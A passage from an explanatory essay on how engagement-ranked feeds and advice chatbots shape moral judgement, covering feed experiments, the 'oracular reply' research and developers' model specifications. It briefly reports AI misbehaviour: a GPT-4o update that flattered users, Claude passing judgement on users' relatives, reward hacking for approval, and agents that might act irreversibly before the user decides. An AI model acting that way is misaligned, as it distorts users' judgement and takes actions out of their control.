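The researchers adjusted for events on particular days, because a shocking news story could produce the same pattern by attracting likes one day and provoking more outrage the next. The result held, and two experiments with a total of 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter also supported it. People in politically extreme networks, where outrage was more common, responded less to likes, perhaps because they could already see what others expected of them.

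The study measured the outrage people expressed, which may differ from what they felt. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a message, then asked other people to judge how outraged the writer had been. The readers inferred more outrage than the writers reported. The woman may therefore think that strangers condemn late cancellations more fiercely than they do.

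Ranking algorithms can distort people's sense of what is normal to post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies of 7,295 people in total using simulated feeds. Ranking by engagement filled the feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the user's own side. People then overestimated how normal such posts were, which partly explained why they intended to post more of them. A "bridging" algorithm, designed to favour posts that appeal across political divides, reduced this content but made people underestimate how common some of it was.

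### What people click on and what they say they want

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that it gives people what they want. To test this, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from.

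The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents. Readers only slightly preferred tweets like the ranked ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and for political tweets they preferred the recent ones (by 0.18). The recent tweets came from accounts that users had chosen to follow, so those choices cannot explain all of the anger in the ranked feed.

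Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that each person said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than the platform's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. People apparently prefer not to see their own side criticised even when they have time to think, so asking users what they want would not necessarily make a feed fairer. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, whereas a platform could search for civil posts by political opponents.

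### Experiments that changed people's feeds

An audit can show what a ranking algorithm selects, but not whether the selection changes anyone's mind. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested this by altering users' Facebook and Instagram feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results, which appeared in 2023. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one, removing reshared posts and showing fewer posts from like-minded sources each had no detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes. The chronological feed did change the political content people saw, and they used the platforms less.

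Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a later experiment that targeted hostile posts specifically, with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down some users' feeds for a week and added more of them to other users' feeds.

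On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, while people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Anger also changed by about five points out of 100 in surveys placed in the feed, but these changes did not last until the final survey. Afterwards, 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting what they saw on X.

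The preprint found no statistically significant change in how much people used the platform, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. If people did use X less, a platform that maximises engagement would have a weak reason to leave the hostile posts where they were.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 Americans to X's ranked feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in 2023, regardless of which they had used before. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one shifted views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable,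 compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed how people felt about the two parties.

The accounts that people followed may explain why the effect went only one way. The ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists, and people would still see these accounts if they later returned to the chronological feed. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

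Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings meant to improve feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted constructive posts, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. They had no detectable effect on empathy for political opponents, support for political violence or well-being. People used Facebook and Reddit slightly less but X slightly more, and reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms overall.

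The experiment closest to everyday moral judgement took place on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that researchers assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks. Compared with a chronological feed, the feed ranked by engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the 2024 election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, but they did not post, like or share differently. A third feed, which limited the influence of extreme users, gave people a more accurate view of what others considered acceptable without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

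Ranking can affect judgements of fact as well. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 500 people responded to short political arguments and about 1,000 others then saw feeds built from those arguments. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, a bridging algorithm sometimes brought liberals and conservatives closer together. Another algorithm, which the researchers called the intelligence algorithm, made people's factual judgements more accurate than engagement ranking did.

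### Why the experiments disagree

An experiment that switches users to a chronological feed may leave much of the influence in place, because users still see hostile posts if they follow hostile people. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, a much more direct test of whether those posts affect people.

Turning on a ranked feed can also have a different effect from turning it off. Most people in the Meta experiments had been using ranked feeds for years and had probably already followed accounts that the ranking suggested. If the ranking had changed their views in 2015, switching it off for a few months in 2020 might not change them back. The results from X fit this explanation, although X is a different platform with a different owner.

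Researchers also measured different outcomes. People's feelings about political parties are often long-standing, while opinions about a recent event or about what other users find acceptable may change more easily. This could explain why X's ranking changed views on the Trump investigations but not feelings about parties. But Piccardi and colleagues did change those feelings in a week, perhaps because their experiment changed the amount of hostile content much more than X's ranking did.

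The effects are also small enough to be hard to measure. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be negligible or almost twice the estimate, though even 4.06 degrees would be too small a change to count as a conversion.

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users while everyone else kept posting as before. If a platform changed every feed, people who write for attention might learn to post differently, and the total effect could be larger. Stray and colleagues also could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

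The experiments measured nearly all political outcomes, and none asked people to judge their own conduct or a quarrel at home. A feed full of posts about selfish relatives might affect the woman's view of her sister more than political posts affect party loyalty, because she has less practice arguing against them. Or it might affect her less, because she knows her sister and has never met most of the people she votes against.

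### The EU's option of a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some control over ranking. Very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. Platforms must also explain the main factors in their rankings, and the largest must assess and reduce the risks their recommendation systems create for society.

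A feed without profiling cannot detect that one woman lingers on posts about selfish sisters and then show her more of them. But it need not be chronological, since a platform could show everyone the posts with the most replies nationwide. That might still favour outrage.

The option also helps only the people who choose it. In the American experiment on X, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed, which was the default. People who switch after years of ranked posts will probably still follow many of the accounts they found that way, and so remain under much of the same influence. The option would help more if people had it when they first joined, or if the platform also helped them review whom they follow.

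### How feeds differ from chatbots

Feeds and chatbots can both steer moral judgement while learning from users' responses, but they do it in different ways.

| | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Users see the posts, but not the ones that the ranking left out | Users see the verdict, but not the training or instructions behind it |
| Personal fit | Selects existing posts by predicting the user's response | Writes a new reply about the user's own situation |
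| Trust | Users can trust some authors and not others, but may mistake like counts for public opinion | Users receive the whole answer from one adviser |
| Ease of audit | Researchers can compare it with a chronological feed | Researchers can repeat a question with one detail changed |

Researchers face different limits when they audit feeds and chatbots. A feed depends on what other people have posted that day, so nobody can repeat a test exactly. Researchers can ask a chatbot the same scripted question hundreds of times, but they have no neutral baseline like the chronological feed. Private conversations are also harder to collect than posts, and the companies that run feeds and chatbots can change their systems during a study.

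The gap between what people respond to and what they say they want probably exists with chatbots too. A developer that trains a model to win approval or lengthen conversations is also relying on responses that may differ from what users would want on reflection. The theory of induced preference change also applies, because it describes the incentive behind social reward hacking by AI companions. Asking users to rate replies more thoughtfully may not be enough to correct this, because even after thinking it over, people may prefer a reply that blames the sister, much as Twitter users still preferred a feed that spared their own side.

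The effects of feeds are small, but those of chatbots may be larger. A feed usually influences users gradually through many posts by other people, most of which have nothing to do with the user's own problem, whereas a chatbot can argue about that problem directly. Seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved political views by 0.12 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive chatbot conversation in the eight-week experiment described earlier moved views on basic income by 0.36. This comparison is rough because the two studies asked about different topics, but it is a reason not to take weak results from feeds as evidence that chatbots are harmless.

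The findings about social norms apply less directly to chatbots, because a chatbot does not show its user strangers approving of outrage. It can still tell the woman that most people would have cancelled too, and she has no like count to check this against.

The experiment on X also suggests a better way to test AI moral advisers. The trial that blocked ChatGPT users from AI for two weeks measured only what happens when people stop using it. To find out whether a chatbot has already changed how people judge their families, researchers would also need to recruit people who have never asked one for advice and randomly assign some of them to start.

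## Ways to advise without replacing the user's judgement

The developer of a chatbot can choose both what to show people and how much of the judging to leave to them, while the designer of a feed can only choose what to show. Suppose an accounts clerk notices that a colleague has claimed £60 for two taxi rides he probably never took. She likes him and knows he is short of money. She asks a chatbot, "Should I report my colleague?"

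| Kind of reply | Example | What it gives her | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Yes. Tell your manager this week." | A quick end to her indecision | She has no argument to check, or to use in the next case |
| Verdict with reasons | "Yes. You handle the accounts, so keeping quiet would involve you, and it's unfair to people who claim honestly." | An argument she can compare with what she knows | Once she has the answer, she may skip the argument |
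| Competing considerations | "Reporting him is fair to honest colleagues. But he could lose his job over £60, and you may be wrong about the taxis." | Points she may have missed, and the final say | She still has to weigh them, which may be where she was stuck |
| Socratic questions | "How sure are you that he didn't take the taxis? What would you want a colleague to do if the claims were yours?" | Practice at judging, and a conclusion she can explain | Time and effort, with no outside opinion at the end |

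In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, adding reasons to moral advice did not change how readily people accepted it, so giving a verdict with reasons may not be as good a compromise as it looks.

The most useful reply might be a fact missing from all four, such as whether her contract obliges her to report suspected fraud. This would not replace her judgement, and it might settle the matter.

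A chatbot can also combine these replies, and the order probably matters. If it first asks what she is inclined to do and why, she will have a view of her own to compare with its verdict.

### Making replies less like an oracle's

Cheng and colleagues found that people often ask chatbots to settle personal questions for them, and also tried to change how models reply. They call a reply oracular if it supplies the interpretation, decision or script itself. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", advising them to do one is oracular, even with good evidence. Describing what PhD programmes involve or encouraging the person to reflect is not. By this definition, the first two replies to the clerk are oracular and the last two are not.

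Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the replies. It agreed with two human annotators slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.64 and 0.66, compared with 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The simpler of the two interventions added a statement of the user's goal to each question:

- **Self-discovery:** the user wants to work the matter out for themselves.
- **Learning:** the user wants lasting understanding and skill.
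- **Fast answer:** the user wants the answer as quickly and directly as possible.

The researchers tested these statements on seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using questions that had originally received oracular replies. The self-discovery statement consistently reduced oracular replies, and the fast-answer statement increased them. The learning statement slightly reduced them in most models. Just telling a model to think about the user's long-term goals was not enough.

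In another version, the model had to pick one of the three goals before replying. The three commercial models picked a fast answer as the goal for 47% to 58% of questions, while the four smaller open models did so for at most 8%. These were guesses, because nobody had asked the users what they wanted. The clerk's question fits any of the three goals, and a model that assumes she is in a hurry will give her a verdict.

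The other intervention was further training on 6,821 examples. Each example paired a question's original, oracular reply with a less oracular one that Gemini had written. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, a technique that trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. It gives each reply a score based on how much the training has changed its probability:

score = β × ln(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original model)

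Training then raises the preferred reply's score relative to the other's. The same curve that reward models use turns the gap between the scores into a probability. The researchers set β to 0.1. If the new model is four times as likely as the original to question the clerk and a quarter as likely to give her a verdict, the gap is about 0.28, which gives a probability of only 57%. Training would therefore keep widening the gap. With a higher β, a smaller change in the model would be enough to reach the same probability.

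The extra training reduced oracular replies about as much as stating the user's goal did. The researchers could test it only on the four open models because they could not retrain the commercial ones. Gemini wrote the preferred replies and was also the main judge, so the retrained models may partly have learned to produce replies that Gemini rates as non-oracular. The human annotators broadly agreed with Gemini, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

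### The loss of quality

The models that became least oracular also received the lowest quality scores from an automated reward model. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, and Cheng and colleagues think the reward model gave these lower scores because they were less immediately helpful. If so, the lower scores partly reflect how the reward model measures quality. But users who wanted an answer might have rated the questions poorly too.

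The researchers then showed 198 people pairs of replies, one oracular and one from a retrained model. People preferred the retrained model's reply 46% of the time. When asked instead which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the retrained model's 53.1% of the time, a rise of about 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 12.9). The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but 53.1% is not statistically distinguishable from an even split, so people did not clearly see the less oracular replies as better even for this purpose.

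Cheng and colleagues did not measure how the replies affected users. The clerk might think carefully about the chatbot's questions, or ignore them and ask a different chatbot for a verdict. The study shows that developers can change the replies fairly easily, but it does not show that changing them protects anyone's judgement.

### Making people think first

Some designs require people to do part of the work before they get the AI's answer. In *To trust or to think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several of these on 199 people making nutrition decisions with an AI's help. One design asked for the person's own decision first, and another made them wait for the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than just explaining the AI's suggestions did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The same conflict between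 what helps people and what they like appeared in the oracle study.

The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who enjoy it less are more likely to over-rely on AI. Forcing people to think may therefore be least effective for the people who need it most.

In *AI, help me think—but for myself* (2025), Leon Reicherts and co-authors compared two AIs in an investment task. One recommended what to do, while the other responded to the reasoning people had already given for their own decisions. The second fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, though the first offered more new ideas and took less effort to use. A moral adviser could work like the second by asking the clerk to write down what she would do and why, then pointing out that she has not considered whether the claim was a mistake.

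Researchers can score the outcomes of investment and nutrition decisions, as well as answers to the fraction problems on which feedback led people to ask for fewer full answers, but there is no agreed answer to whether the clerk should report her colleague. The closest evidence on personal questions is the three-week trial in which people asked a balanced chatbot for verdicts slightly less often than they asked a flattering or a challenging one. The balanced chatbot offered perspectives rather than Socratic questions, and asking for fewer verdicts does not show that people judged better. A stronger test would randomly assign people with real dilemmas to one of the four kinds of reply, then ask them to judge a new case alone.

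Even a verdict can make someone think. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which people's feelings about how a coin landed reflected what they had already wanted. Similarly, if a chatbot tells the clerk to report her colleague and she feels dismayed, she has learned something about her own view. But nobody thinks a coin knows better than they do, whereas the clerk may trust the chatbot enough to take her reluctance as a sign of weakness.

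### What developers say their models should do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. One of its five core values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

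Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines their agency by "substituting its own judgment". According to the passage, the model should consider how the user might feel after more thought and can help them reflect, for example by pointing out that they may later regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision they have made.

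If the clerk asks for help reporting her colleague, the chatbot could therefore suggest that she check the taxi receipts first. Even if it predicts that she would, on reflection, prefer to send him a friendly note, it should not write one in place of the report.

OpenAI also does not want its models to moralise. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it rejects training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and a reply that presses the user to justify the business ethically counts as a violation. This example concerns unrequested moral advice, so it does not settle what to tell someone who asks for a moral opinion.

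On dependence, the same post says OpenAI intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) also ruled out using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports these commitments are unchanged.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and character the company wants its model to have, using words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's use of principles and rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic judges reliance partly by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while also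 helping them find support elsewhere.

Both companies judge reliance by what the user would think of it on reflection. This test is harder to apply to moral advice than to code. The clerk might be happy to let an accountant do her taxes for life, but dismayed to find that she had let a chatbot settle every question of loyalty for five years. A chatbot that has only today's question to go on cannot easily detect whether it is encouraging reliance that the user would reject on reflection.

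OpenAI added its guidance on supporting agency as a default, which users and developers can override. The clerk could ask for a straight answer and expect to get one. A company building an advice app on OpenAI's model could presumably also instruct it to always give a verdict. Mowshowitz makes a different criticism, that many of the revised Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

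### Whether models follow these rules

Written rules show what a company intends, but its models may not fully follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". OpenAI explains that training can lag behind changes to the rules, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches behaviour that breaks them. It adds that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere.

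The company has built test scenarios that cover as much of the Spec as possible, and reports that newer models comply better. A small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. A good overall score could also hide poor behaviour on moral questions, because the scenarios include only a few examples for each part of the Spec.

*SpecEval* (2025) audits how well models follow their developers' published rules and reports that significant gaps remain. One of its examples is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, although OpenAI's Spec already prohibited sycophancy.

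Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Sharma and colleagues found Claude judging users' partners and parents in conversations from December 2025. Those conversations took place before Anthropic published the January 2026 version of the constitution, so they can't show whether that version made a difference.

Cheng and colleagues ran their experiments on less oracular replies between June and August 2026, before OpenAI added its guidance on agency. Researchers could repeat them on models trained under that guidance. If those models still treated about half of personal questions as needing a fast answer, the guidance would have changed little in practice.

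### When people need a verdict

A chatbot that never gives a verdict can be evasive. If the clerk asks twice for an opinion and gets a list of considerations both times, she may reasonably suspect the company is protecting itself. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes a line from an earlier Spec that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". Refusing to reach a conclusion can also be a form of agenda, because it suggests the case is evenly balanced.

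Some moral questions are not evenly balanced. Suppose a user asks whether to report a colleague, a nurse who takes painkillers meant for patients and gives the patients salt water instead. Listing three points for reporting the nurse and three against would make a serious wrong look like a matter of taste. A comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that vaguely presenting both sides is "not good enough for high stakes situations" and that AI should distinguish clearly between facts and values. The patients are in pain because of the nurse, and a chatbot should state that fact plainly. How much loyalty the user owes the nurse is a question of value, but few people would think loyalty could justify silence here.

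In a good reply, the chatbot could therefore say that someone must stop the nurse today, and leave the user to decide whether to speak to the nurse as well. The developer would have to decide which wrongs are clear enough for the chatbot to name, and could do so openly by publishing examples of hard cases.

Many users also want direction. Cheng and colleagues asked the 52 people who had donated their chat histories how they would like an AI to respond to subjective personal questions. Twenty-four wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and being helped to reach their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards help with their own conclusion, and six leaned towards being told. The participants had just seen a report on their own habits, which may have influenced their answers.

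People may also say they want one kind of advice but choose another when they read a reply. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes a 2023 experiment in which people preferred ChatGPT's ethical advice to Appiah's 59.6% of the time. Appiah reportedly thought this was because the AI was persuasive and had found a "cultural average". If he is right, a reply can be popular because it is well put and agrees with what most people already think. Those qualities would not help the clerk much if her case was unusual.

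The way an assistant presents competing considerations can steer people, just as a Socratic assistant's questions can. In replying to the clerk, an assistant might open with honesty, fairness and the firm's losses, then mention in the last line that her colleague could lose his job. Most readers could guess which way the reply leans even though it contains no verdict.

A chatbot could reduce this influence by asking the clerk for her own list first and adding only what she has missed, though it would still decide what counts as missing. It could also give its own view: "I lean towards reporting him, mainly because you handle the accounts. I'd change my mind if he had simply mixed up the dates." She would then have some direction, as many of the donors wanted, and know what to check before acting on it.

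### Moving beyond chat

Cheng and colleagues suspect that conversation itself encourages people to treat AI as an oracle, because a chatbot combines a person's warm tone with a machine's ready answer to every question. They therefore call for other interfaces, such as AI agents that carry out tasks for the user and interfaces that software generates to suit the task.

They did not build or test such an adviser, but the clerk's case suggests how one might work. It could give her a page instead of a message, separating what she saw from what she has assumed, listing the people affected, and leaving space for her to say what matters most. This would resemble the early designs for AI moral advisers, in which users weighted their values. She could easily see that she had never confirmed whether her colleague took the taxis, which a paragraph might obscure. However, whoever designed the page would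 still influence her by choosing its headings.

AI agents could make the problem worse. A chatbot that says "report him" leaves the clerk to write the email and decide whether to send it. If she tells an agent to "deal with this", it might report him before she has even considered whether to. An agent designed to protect her judgement would need to ask her before taking any step she could not undo.

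Cheng and colleagues also suggest systems that infer what users want in the long term. They cite a study in which people benefited from reflecting on an AI's inferences about them, whether or not the inferences were accurate. But a system that infers that the clerk avoids conflict could use that inference either to help her face a difficult conversation or to keep her coming back for reassurance.

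In the meantime, chat apps could make a much smaller change that might help, which is to put two buttons under each personal question, one for an answer and one for help in deciding. The second button would offer something that one of the donors wrote "never felt like an option", which was asking AI to help them work things out for themselves.
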